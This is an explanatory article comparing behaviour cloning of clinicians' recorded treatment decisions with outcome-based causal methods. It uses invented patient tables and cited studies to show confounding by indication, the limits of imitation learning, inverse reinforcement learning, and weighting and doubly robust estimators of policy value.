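# Copying clinicians' decisions versus learning treatment from patient outcomes

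## What do treatment records show, and what do they leave out?

Hospitals and clinics keep electronic records of each patient's age, diagnoses, test results, the treatments clinicians chose and what happened afterwards. Researchers use these records to build models that recommend treatments. One method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the recorded decision and offers the prediction as advice. Another, outcome-based learning, uses what happened to patients to estimate which treatments would serve them best. The two methods can produce different advice from the same records. This difference matters both for a small statistical model that covers one drug on one ward and for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when people ask them about treatment.

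*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) examines a treatment decision with no settled answer: how much diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, to give a patient hospitalized with acute heart failure who then develops a kidney injury. The clinician has to choose between relieving the congestion and protecting the blood supply to the organs. Earlier patients' records show which treatment each patient received and how they fared, but no document shows how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment.

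### Policies and potential outcomes

A policy is a rule that uses a patient's known characteristics to assign a treatment, or a probability to each possible treatment. A guideline that recommends statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) to anyone whose cardiovascular risk exceeds 10% is a policy. So are the habits of a hospital ward, even if unwritten. The policy that the clinicians in a set of records were in effect following is called the behaviour policy. It usually consists of probabilities rather than fixed choices, because colleagues disagree and circumstances vary.

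To compare policies, we need to describe what a treatment does to a patient, usually in terms of potential outcomes. For a treatment A that a patient either gets (A=1) or does not get (A=0), Y¹ is the patient's outcome with it and Y⁰ the outcome without it. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of two imaginary heart-transplant patients. Zeus dies within five days of the operation but would have lived without it. Hera is alive after five days and would have been alive anyway. The transplant therefore caused Zeus's death and had no effect on Hera's survival, but nobody could learn this from their charts, because each chart records only the outcome that followed the treatment the patient received. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Collecting data on more patients does not solve it, because one outcome is missing for every new patient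 too.

Researchers can sometimes recover averages over many patients, which are a more modest target. To choose between policies, they need the policy value, the average outcome patients would have if clinicians followed the policy. In symbols, it is V(π) = E[Y^π(X)], where π is the policy, X is the patient's characteristics, π(X) is the treatment the policy picks for them, Y^π(X) is the outcome under that treatment, and E is the average over the population. Gutman and colleagues argue that a model can be worth having even if it doesn't get the effect right for every patient. Where guidelines are unclear, they consider it a reasonable goal for patients to do better on average under the model's recommendations than under current practice.

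Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives the name "treatment problem" to the task that patient and clinician face together, and writes it as a search for the best policy:

π* = arg max over π of E_π[U(A, X)]

Here U is the patient's utility, a number for how good the result is from the patient's point of view, and the solution π* is the policy with the highest expected utility. For statins, utility would have to cover strokes and heart attacks as well as side effects such as muscle pain or diarrhoea, and patients differ in how much they mind each. Partly for that reason, Weisenthal thinks an exact solution is unattainable in most cases. The arithmetic below avoids this difficulty by counting survival as 1 and death as 0, so that expected utility is the survival rate.

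### Outcomes among the treated, and outcomes if treated

An invented set of records covers 2,000 patients with the same illness, which has one treatment. Half have a severe form and half a mild one. Clinicians treated most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Survived | Not treated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (1,000 patients) | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
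| Mild (1,000 patients) | 100 | 85 (85%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All (2,000 patients) | 1,000 | 625 (62.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

Survival is 20 points higher with treatment among severe patients and 5 points lower among mild patients. Someone who read only the bottom row would miss this difference and conclude that the treatment is dangerous, since overall survival is 62.5% with it and 85% without.

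The 62.5% is the average outcome among the patients whom clinicians treated, written E[Y|A=1]. The average outcome if clinicians treated everybody is a different quantity, written E[Y|do(A=1)]. The computer scientist Judea Pearl suggested the "do" to mark an intervention, in which somebody sets the treatment instead of leaving it to usual practice. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers and lung cancer. Stained fingers predict cancer because they are a sign of smoking. Scrubbing them clean is an intervention, but nobody expects it to change the risk of cancer.

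Estimating E[Y|do(A=1)], the average survival if everyone were treated, from the table requires assuming that treated and untreated patients of the same severity were alike in everything else that affects survival. Because the example is invented, we can stipulate that they were. The 60% survival rate among the 900 treated severe patients would then also apply to the other 100 if they were treated. If clinicians treated everyone, 600 severe patients and 850 mild ones would survive, or 72.5% of the 2,000. If they treated no one, 400 severe patients and 900 mild ones would survive, or 65%. Treatment therefore raises average survival by 7.5 percentage points, although the crude comparison makes it appear to lower survival by 22.5 points.

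The whole discrepancy comes from the mix of severe and mild cases in each group. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 900 had severe illness, while 900 of the 1,000 untreated patients had mild illness. The crude comparison is therefore mostly between severely ill patients who were treated and mildly ill patients who were not.

Of the clinicians' 2,000 patients, 1,475 (73.75%) survived. This is better than the result of treating everyone or treating no one, because the clinicians mostly gave the treatment to the patients it helps. The best policy on these numbers is to treat every severe patient and no mild ones, which would give 75% survival. A model that copied the clinicians' more common decision in each row would learn the same policy.

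Such reversals also occur in real data. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reanalyzes the records of two kidney stone treatments with overall success rates of 78% and 83%. The treatment with the lower overall rate had better results for both small and large stones. Stone size was associated with the choice of treatment, as severity is in the table.

### Why sensible prescribing distorts the comparison

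A confounder is a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, such as severity in the table. Confounding by indication arises because clinicians treat patients for reasons that also predict how those patients will fare. *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* shows that this requires no mistake: a sensible doctor prescribes only to patients who need the drug and puts the neediest first, which already makes treated and untreated patients hard to compare. In a hypothetical example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death, but physicians prescribe it mainly to people at high cardiovascular risk, so those who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not. A doctor who mistook the second figure for the drug's effect would withhold aspirin from patients it could save.

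Differences in prognosis bias a comparison of treated and untreated patients only if clinicians also treat the groups at different rates. *Personalization of medicine requires better observational evidence* (Middelburg, Arbous and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an invented intensive-care unit of 600 patients. Blood transfusion lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in each of three groups, but physicians transfuse 25% of the lowest-risk group, 50% of the middle group and 90% of the highest-risk group. As a result, transfusion appears to raise mortality by 17 percentage points when all transfused patients are compared with all the others.

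Clinicians' preference for treating sicker patients need not be extreme to hide a treatment's benefit. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated a treatment with a true odds ratio for death of 0.6, which lowers the risk of dying from 35% to 24% for a patient at median risk. An odds ratio of 1.0 means no effect, and a higher one means harm. When 30% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk patients got the treatment, the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.0, so the treatment appeared to have no effect. When the rates were 15% and 85%, the odds ratio was 1.6, so the treatment appeared harmful. A larger database does not correct this error, because it comes from how clinicians allocated the treatment and not from chance.

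Many observational studies, which analyse treatments that clinicians chose in ordinary practice, linked digoxin, an old heart drug, to a higher risk of death. The DIG trial of 1997 compared digoxin with placebo in 6,800 patients with heart failure. *Digoxin Revisited* reports that after an average of 37 months, 34.8% of the digoxin group and 35.1% of the placebo group had died, and fewer patients on digoxin had been hospitalised for worsening heart failure. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (2015), a review by Ziff and colleagues that pooled trials and observational studies, likewise found a neutral effect on mortality in the trials. A commentary on that review, *Trials are best, ignore the rest*, attributes the higher death risk in the observational studies to clinicians giving digoxin preferentially to sicker patients. It also suggests that those studies may be one reason why many clinicians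 still treat the drug as a last resort. If so, reserving digoxin for the sickest patients will make it look even more harmful in later records.

### Randomisation, and why it is often missing

A randomised trial assigns treatment by a coin flip, or a computer's equivalent, regardless of severity. If a fair coin had assigned the 2,000 patients in the table, each arm would have contained about 500 severe and 500 mild patients. About 72.5% of the treated patients would have survived, compared with about 65% of the untreated. The crude comparison of these rates would then give the treatment's effect, and E[Y|A=1] would equal E[Y|do(A=1)], provided that patients stuck to their assigned treatment. Hernán and Robins explain why randomisation works by imagining that the staff mixed up the two groups and treated the wrong one. In a large trial the result would be the same, because the groups are interchangeable.

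Randomisation balances severity and other patient factors across treatment groups, including factors that nobody measured or knew mattered. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the trial grows. No calculation on ordinary records guarantees this balance, so randomised results are the benchmark for judging estimates from records.

A trial's average result may not show which patients to treat. In the table's example, a trial would find an average gain of 7.5 points, and a hospital that then treated everyone would achieve 72.5% survival, less than its clinicians achieved by their own judgement. Finding the 75% policy requires separate results for severe and mild patients. Middelburg and colleagues note that cost keeps most trials too small for such subgroups. They cite an analysis of 32 large trials in which all but one had a significant difference in benefit between the patients at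 highest and lowest risk. They call for more and better observational research, arguing that physicians base decisions on the same characteristics that change how well a treatment works, so better records of those characteristics would help both to remove the confounding and to show who benefits. Simulations by Sjoding and colleagues suggest caution about this proposal, because a large study with a poor measure of severity can find, with great statistical confidence, that a good treatment is harmful.

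Many treatment decisions have never been tested in a trial. Hernán and Robins doubt that an ethics committee would let researchers assign scarce donor hearts at random, and add that patients assigned to the other arm might not accept it. Trials are also slow. *Heart failure evidence update 2026* reports that the recent DIGIT-HF trial followed 1,212 patients for a median of 36 months to compare digitoxin, a relative of digoxin, with placebo in just one kind of patient. The rate of death or first admission for heart failure was 18% lower with digitoxin. Ajabnoor (2026), in *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, lists rare side effects, long-term outcomes and vulnerable patients among the subjects for which ethics, logistics and money most often limit trials. Clinicians have to treat patients in the meantime, and they record each decision.

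A model can use those records in two ways. It can copy clinicians' decisions, learning that they treated 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones and recommending accordingly, without using the survival figures. Or it can learn from the outcomes. It then has to estimate that 72.5% of patients would survive if all were treated and 65% if none were, using records in which 62.5% of treated patients and 85% of untreated patients survived.

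## What does a model learn by copying clinicians' decisions?

Behaviour cloning turns treatment into a prediction problem. Each training example pairs what the record held about a patient at the time of a decision, x, with the treatment the clinician chose, a. The model gives every treatment a probability, π(a | x), and training adjusts the model until the recorded decisions are as probable as possible. Over n decisions the objective is:

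π̂ = arg max over π of Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text with the same objective.

Clinicians treated 900 of the 1,000 severe patients in the invented records above. For these patients the sum is 900 log p + 100 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of treatment, and it is largest at p = 0.9. For mild patients the maximum is at p = 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the survival figures, so the clone would still recommend treatment to severe patients with probability 0.9 even if every treated severe patient had died.

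### Why the clone approaches the behaviour policy

As the number of records grows, the average log-likelihood approaches an expectation that splits into two parts:

E[log π(A | X)] = −E[H(π_b(· | X))] − E[KL(π_b(· | X) ‖ π(· | X))]

π_b is the behaviour policy, and H is its entropy, which measures how unpredictable clinicians' choices are among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The model does not affect this term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over treatments of π_b(a | x) log[π_b(a | x) / π(a | x)]. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the clinicians' and positive otherwise. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the divergence from the behaviour policy. For severe patients, a model that gave treatment a probability of 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.37 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.04 at a probability of 0.8 and zero at 0.9.

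Weisenthal points out that this objective leaves out utility, which is the essence of the treatment problem. Copying can pass on good evidence if the clinicians followed it, but it will not help if the medical community does not know how to treat a disease.

The objective also leaves out how patients respond to treatment. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) writes the likelihood of a series of decisions as the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action, and each new state given the last state and action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which only the action terms depend on the policy and the rest are constant. A patient's falling blood pressure can be an input to the next prediction, but it does not count against the treatment that came before it.

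This is why theorists measure a clone against the people it copies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define a clone's shortfall as the expert's expected reward minus the clone's, and they stress that the "expert" may be any policy, good or bad.

### What a clone inherits

A model trained well to copy clinicians' decisions correctly estimates how often they gave each treatment to patients with a given record. Problems arise when someone uses that estimate as advice about which treatment to give.

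The clone repeats clinicians' errors. In the invented records, clinicians left 100 severe patients untreated, which led to 20 extra deaths, and treated 100 mild patients, which led to 5. A clone that recommends treatment at the clinicians' own rates would cause the same 25 extra deaths per 2,000 patients. Developers can avoid these deaths by having the model always recommend the clinicians' most common choice for each type of patient, which removes occasional lapses. But if the most common choice is wrong, this makes outcomes worse. If clinicians had treated 60% of mild patients, 87% of mild patients would have survived. A clone that followed the majority would treat all of them, and survival would fall to 85%. An accurate clone also copies bias, so if clinicians treat one group of patients less often for no medical reason, the clone will too.

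A clone also cannot use information that clinicians relied on but did not record. Suppose the clinicians judged severity at the bedside and never wrote it down. In the records, the 2,000 patients look alike and 1,000 of them were treated, so the clone learns to treat half of all patients regardless of severity. Survival among severe patients would then be 50%, halfway between 60% with treatment and 40% without. Among mild patients it would be 87.5%, halfway between 85% with treatment and 90% without. Overall, 68.75% would survive, compared with 73.75% under the clinicians.

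| Policy | Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90% | 10% | 73.75% |
| Clone, severity recorded | 90% | 10% | 73.75% |
| Clone, severity not recorded | 50% | 50% | 68.75% |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Treat no one | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Best policy | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The clone predicts treatment for half the patients, and clinicians did treat half, so its probabilities would exactly match fresh records from the same ward. Yet if it chose the treatments, 100 more patients in every 2,000 would die than under the clinicians. If a clone always output the most common choice, one extra treated or untreated patient in the records would decide whether it treated everyone or no one, because the two choices are tied. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram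 and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which naive imitation learns a single policy for each set of observed characteristics, although the experts were also adapting to characteristics missing from the data.

Readers may also mistake the frequency of a treatment for evidence that it works. A probability of 0.9 means that clinicians treated nine in ten such patients, perhaps because the treatment saves lives, or because it is customary, cheap or the default on the order form. When severity is unrecorded, treating everyone would save 150 more of the 2,000 patients than treating no one, yet a reader could take the clone's 50% to mean that the choice hardly matters.

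### When a clone does as well as the clinicians

When severity was recorded, the clone in the table matched the clinicians exactly. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when such a match is guaranteed in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). They describe each situation with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and assume that the imitator never observes the outcomes. They call the expert's performance "imitable" if the observed data determine a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes in every system that fits the diagram.

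Their first theorem covers an imitator that has all the inputs the expert used. If no hidden factor influences both the expert's action and something else in the diagram, copying the expert's probabilities reproduces the expert's results. For a single decision the reason takes one line. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y | a, x]

and when π(a | x) equals the clinicians' own P(a | x), the sum is simply the average outcome in the records. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to a series of decisions. Their formula multiplies each recorded outcome by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the expert's at every step. For a perfect clone all these ratios are 1, so the formula returns the expert's average.

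A driving example shows what happens when an input is missing. A model uses drone footage of a motorway to learn when a driver accelerates. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, X, but not the tail light of the car in front, L, which the driver can see. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified version, X, L and the action are each 0 or 1. X is a fair coin flip, and L equals X half the time, at random. The right action is 1 when X and L are equal and 0 when they differ. The driver always chooses the right action and scores 1.

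For any value of X, the driver chose action 1 half the time, so a perfect clone does the same. The clone does not have L, so its choice matches the right action only by chance, and its average score is 0.5. More footage or a better learning algorithm would not help, because every policy that uses X alone has the same average score.

In cases between these two, the imitator lacks some of the expert's inputs but can manage without them. The test for this is the π-backdoor criterion. The first step is to delete the arrows that leave the action in the diagram, which removes the action's own effects. Any path that still connects the action to the outcome runs through the reasons for the action. A set of the imitator's inputs passes the test if holding those inputs fixed blocks every such path. In the motorway example, a path runs from the action back to the tail light and on to the outcome, and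 nothing in the footage blocks it. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect the outcome, positions and speeds would be enough.

In medicine, the harmless case would arise if a ward chose between two drugs based on what the pharmacy had in stock. If stock is not otherwise related to patient outcomes, a clone is no worse for lacking stock records. Severity is different because it affects both treatment and survival.

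The second theorem shows that the criterion is both sufficient and necessary. If some set of inputs passes, cloning the expert's choices given those inputs reproduces the expert's results. If none passes, the diagram cannot guarantee that any policy computed from the data will match the expert. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which was half the score on the motorway and five percentage points in the hospital table.

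Zhang and colleagues found that in some cases where the diagram doesn't guarantee a policy that performs as well as the expert, the frequencies in the data can be used to find one. In one such case, the expert and a policy that always picks action 0 both succeed 82% of the time. But finding that policy requires data on what followed each action, so the method is no longer pure cloning.

### Matching an expert and knowing a policy's value

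Zhang and colleagues show that it is possible to match the clinicians' results without being able to say what those results are. A policy's effect is "identifiable" if the diagram and the observed data determine it uniquely.

Suppose an action affects an intermediate measurement, the measurement affects the outcome, and no hidden factor interferes. A model that copies the expert's actions will then achieve the expert's results, so the expert is imitable. But if nobody recorded the outcome, the policy's value is not identifiable, meaning that no one can determine from the data how good those results are. A hospital in this position could copy another hospital's prescribing and be sure of equal survival without knowing whether survival was 50% or 90%.

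An imitator may also be unable to match the expert even when every policy's value can be computed. In another of the paper's examples, a hidden coin flip sets the expert's action and determines which action is right, so the expert always succeeds. The action's full effect passes through a recorded intermediate step, so every policy's value can be computed, but every policy open to the imitator has a value of 0.5. The hospital table has the same structure when severity is missing. A randomised trial would show the value of treating everyone and of treating no one, but no policy that ignores severity can reach the clinicians' 73.75%.

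### Small errors over many decisions

These theorems apply to a clone that has learned the expert's probabilities exactly. A real clone has small errors, which can compound over a long series of decisions. One unusual dose puts the patient in a state that clinicians seldom produced, where the clone has few examples and is more likely to err again. In the standard analysis that Foster and colleagues review, the shortfall can grow with the square of the number of decisions. They prove that it grows only in proportion to that number if training uses the log-likelihood above, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and one rule applies at every step.

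Their basic results also assume that the model can represent the expert's policy, which it cannot do if it lacks the expert's inputs. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested cloning on simulated robots whose controllers lacked some of the expert's information. They gave the clone only inputs chosen with a version of the backdoor criterion. It reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps, 71% in one that takes about 700, and 31% with a humanoid robot that needed more than 1,000. Simulated robots are only a rough guide to treating patients, but a stay in intensive care can also involve hundreds of decisions.

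### When extra inputs make the clone worse

Missing inputs do a lot of damage, but giving the clone everything in the record can also make it worse. Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left lane to a version of the motorway example in which positions and speeds are enough. The left car's braking depends on the unseen tail light and on the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. A clone that ignored the left car reproduced the expert's outcomes almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions, while the distance for a clone that used it was 0.29. Among moments when the left car brakes equally hard, the tail light and the weather become correlated, because each is an alternative explanation for the braking. Using the left car as an input therefore adds a non-causal association between the driver's action and the outcome.

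de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a related failure. A model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model does not brake. A model trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to rely on the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well. Causal confusion is this mistaking of something that accompanies a decision for its cause.

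Tests on stored data do not catch the problem, because the light still predicts the human driver's braking in that data. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation that compared a model given the car's past positions with one that was not. The model with the history predicted held-out human decisions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model.

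Models trained on hospital records have many opportunities to make the same mistake. A clinician who decides on a drug with a narrow safety margin will usually order tests of its level in the blood. If the order enters the record before the prescription, a clone can predict the drug from the order. It will then fail to suggest the drug for a patient whose treatment nobody has decided yet. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form of this mistake, in which the clone repeats the previous action. Where most settings stay the same from hour to hour, a model that recommends no change will usually agree with the clinicians, but it will miss the hours when a change matters.

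As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues propose training policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then identifying the right subset either by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the policies and scoring the results. Clinicians can answer questions about hypothetical patients, but running the policies would mean experimenting on real patients.

### When the mix of patients changes

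A clone that isn't given severity also keeps the old ward's treatment rate when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a hospital where 80% of patients are severe installs the clone from the table. Clinicians with the original habits would treat 74% of these patients, and 64.3% would survive. The clone would still treat half, and 57.5% would survive. The survival gap grows from 5 percentage points to 6.8, although neither the treatment nor the clinicians' judgement has changed.

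Tagor and colleagues built this kind of shift into their mazes. In one, wind disturbs a simulated ant's compass. During training, the wind also affects how the expert steers, so the compass reading predicts the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a clone that relies on the compass steers into walls. Across their tasks, the methods that ignored causal structure almost never reached the goal.

Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained on records that lack a factor clinicians used may still choose the wrong treatment when that factor becomes visible later, for instance because the hospital has started to measure it. In one simple case, clinicians gave drug A to 75% of patients and drug B to the rest, always according to an unrecorded biomarker. The records fit two explanations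 equally well: either 75% of the patients had a high level and high levels call for A, or 25% had a high level and high levels call for B. A model that picks the wrong explanation will give every future patient the wrong drug, even when it can see the biomarker.

If the share of high levels is known to be the same now as it was then, the 75% is enough to tell the two rules apart. It would not be enough if half the levels were high, because both rules would then produce equal use of the two drugs. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that imitation can fail this badly when the hidden factor affects how good an action is but not what happens next. When the factor affects what happens next but not how good an action is, the recorded sequence of states contains enough information for imitation to succeed, provided that the records include every kind of patient the model will be used on.

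Some factors hidden from the model are also hidden from the clinician. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish factors that only the expert observes from noise that neither expert nor imitator observes. Their method uses earlier parts of each recorded sequence to correct for the confounding, and they tested it on simulated control tasks.

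### Inferring goals from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring clinicians' goals from their decisions. It searches for a reward function, a score for patients' states and treatments, under which the recorded decisions look close to optimal. A second step finds the policy that maximizes that reward. For example, from decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care, the method might infer that clinicians want to raise the pressure and also keep fluid out of the lungs. A policy that consistently selected treatments to meet those goals could in principle do better than the clinicians.

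Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from clinicians' decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues note that its guarantees, like those for cloning, require the imitator to have the expert's inputs. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. In it, doctors always prescribe treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high, and a quarter of patients have low pressure. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the method may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, even though they made no mistakes. A policy built on the inferred reward would give B to everyone.

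Benac and colleagues tried to measure how much information is missing from real records of low blood pressure in intensive care. A single reward function fitted to all patients matched 63% of clinicians' decisions using all 14 recorded clinical variables and the time, and 55% using the time alone. They then let the reward vary between stays by as little as possible, and the match rose to about 90%. The reward had to vary more than twice as much when the model used only the time. This fits the idea that clinicians act on facts outside the record, but the calculation assumes that they act almost optimally. Ordinary disagreement between doctors would also leave decisions that a single reward function cannot explain, and the authors say that the choice between these explanations depends on prior belief.

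Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, make the weaker assumption that clinicians as a group are roughly right. They inferred a reward from the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Then they removed the half of the treatment histories that departed furthest from it and inferred the reward again. The resulting policies scored consistently higher for patients with low blood pressure, but the gains in sepsis were uneven. They were significantly larger for Black patients than for White patients, which may mean that Black patients' care had departed from the consensus more often. However, these scores measure the inferred reward, not survival. If the consensus on a disease is mistaken, this procedure will discard the histories of patients who were treated correctly.

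### Cloning where outcomes are scarce

A big practical advantage of cloning is that every decision is a training example. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) used records of 78 children, on average under five years old, at a Dallas hospital. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) is a machine that takes over the work of a failing heart or lungs, and staff have to adjust it continually. The records averaged 215 hours per child, so the researchers had roughly 17,000 hours of records showing what clinicians did, but only 78 final outcomes. Few methods could separate the effects of hundreds of adjustments with so few outcomes, and the researchers consider it unethical to test new strategies on children in intensive care.

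They described each hour with 48 numbers, mostly vital signs, machine readings, laboratory results and the changes in these since the previous hour. For each of four quantities, one classifier predicted whether the quantity would change and another predicted whether it would go up or down. They compared decision trees (XGBoost), a conventional neural network, and TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables so that it can work with little data. They tested each model on one child at a time after training it on the other 77.

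TabPFN did best on most of the four quantities, by measures that don't let a model score well just by predicting the usual answer, "no change". Its probabilities were also the best calibrated, meaning they came closest to the frequencies in the records. It therefore describes what happened on this unit well. But the researchers did not use outcomes in training or testing, so these results don't show whether its recommendations would help a child.

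The clone may also have learned partly to predict the illness, because the records did not list the clinicians' adjustments and the team inferred them from changes in the data. If the oxygen pressure in a child's blood moved by more than 25 mmHg within an hour, they assumed that a clinician had acted. Staff directly set only one of the four quantities, the oxygen concentration of the gas supply. The other three are measurements of the child's blood, which can also change because the child is getting better or worse.

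Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues reasonably present their model as a baseline for clinicians' behaviour. A clone can show what a unit usually does and flag unusual decisions for review. Weisenthal criticises imitation but accepts that some of it is important in medicine, because departing from standard practice can cause problems. A clone can also be a starting point for methods that combine imitation with outcomes. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues propose to add reward signals next, and to check whether children suffered more brain injuries when their treatment differed from the model's prediction.

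## How can a treatment policy be learned from outcomes?

In the invented records, 60% of the treated severe patients survived, compared with 40% of the untreated ones. But a policy's value depends on how many severe patients would survive if clinicians treated all of them, and that number can be inferred from the records only under certain assumptions.

### Three assumptions, and which of them data can check

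Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under their recorded treatment: Y = Y¹ if A = 1, and Y = Y⁰ if A = 0. This requires a well-defined treatment. If "treated" covers a low dose and a high dose with different effects, there is no single Y¹. A related condition is that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) gives vaccination against an infectious disease as a case where this condition can fail.

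The assumption of no hidden confounders is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, whether a patient was treated (A) is unrelated to how they would fare with treatment (Y¹) or without it (Y⁰). In symbols, (Y¹, Y⁰) ⊥ A | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption would hold on a ward that assigned treatment by lottery, even if severe patients had better odds than mild ones, as long as the records included severity.

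Positivity means that P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every treatment a that the policy might choose for patients of type x. If clinicians never gave treatment a to such patients, the records contain no outcomes from which to estimate that part of the policy's value.

Researchers can check positivity, at least roughly, by counting patients. In the invented table, every combination of severity and treatment has at least 100. Gutman and colleagues stress that hidden confounders cannot be checked for in the data. Researchers have to rely on clinical knowledge of why patients receive a treatment. They also cannot confirm consistency from the data, because each patient shows only one outcome, but a precise definition of the treatment makes consistency more believable.

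Many researchers do not discuss these assumptions. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies that estimated the effects of treatments that change during a stay in intensive care. Only seven mentioned all three assumptions, and 68% never mentioned positivity. Smit and colleagues think that consistency is often plausible in intensive care and that the other two assumptions are more likely to be violated.

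### Adjustment and weighting for one decision

The assumptions turn an unobservable average into an observable one in two steps:

E[Y^a | X = x] = E[Y^a | A = a, X = x] (no hidden confounders)

E[Y^a | A = a, X = x] = E[Y | A = a, X = x] (consistency)

Positivity guarantees that the records contain patients for the last average. Averaging over the mix of patients then gives the adjustment formula for a policy π:

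V(π) = Σₓ P(x) E[Y | A = π(x), X = x]

The policy of treating only severe patients has an expected survival rate of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%. The clinicians treated 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, so the survival rate in each group is a weighted average of the rates with and without treatment. The overall survival rate in the records is therefore 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 89.5% = 73.75%.

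The sum has a separate term for each type of patient, so the best policy picks the treatment with the higher survival in each row. Researchers often write this rule as treating when the conditional average treatment effect, τ(x) = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x], is positive. Here τ(x) is +20 points for severe patients and −5 for mild ones. If the plausible range for τ(x) includes both benefit and harm, Gutman and colleagues' system makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician.

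Real records describe each patient with so many variables that hardly any two patients match, so a statistical model has to predict the outcome from X and A. One option is a single model that includes the treatment as an input. Gutman and colleagues warn that such a model may give the treatment too little weight among the other inputs and estimate an effect near zero. Separate models for treated and untreated patients avoid this, but each learns only from its own group's data, even for patterns the two groups share. This is a problem when one group is much smaller.

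Inverse probability weighting needs no model of the outcome. It keeps only patients whose recorded treatment agrees with the policy and divides each one's outcome by the propensity, the probability that such a patient received that treatment:

V(π) = E[1{A = π(X)} · Y / P(A | X)]

Here 1{A = π(X)} equals 1 if the recorded treatment matches the policy and 0 otherwise. If clinicians treated nine in ten severe patients, each treated one counts as 1/0.9 patients, so the treated ones represent all the severe patients. The 540 survivors among treated severe patients then count as 600, and the 810 survivors among untreated mild patients count as 900. The total is 1,500 survivors among 2,000 patients, or 75% again.

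For the policy of treating everyone, weighting gives 540/0.9 + 85/0.1 = 1,450 survivors, or 72.5%, which also matches the result of the adjustment formula. But each of the 85 survivors among treated mild patients counts ten times here, so a few chance deaths in that group would change the estimate a lot.

The propensities are the probabilities that behaviour cloning estimates. A well-trained clone can therefore serve as one component of outcome-based learning.

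### Why one wrong model is tolerable

Adjustment fails if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting fails if the propensity model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. Let m(x, a) be the predicted outcome and e(a | x) the estimated propensity:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { m(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + [1{aᵢ = π(xᵢ)} / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · [yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

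The formula starts from the predicted outcome under the policy and adds a weighted average of the model's errors among patients whose treatment matched the policy.

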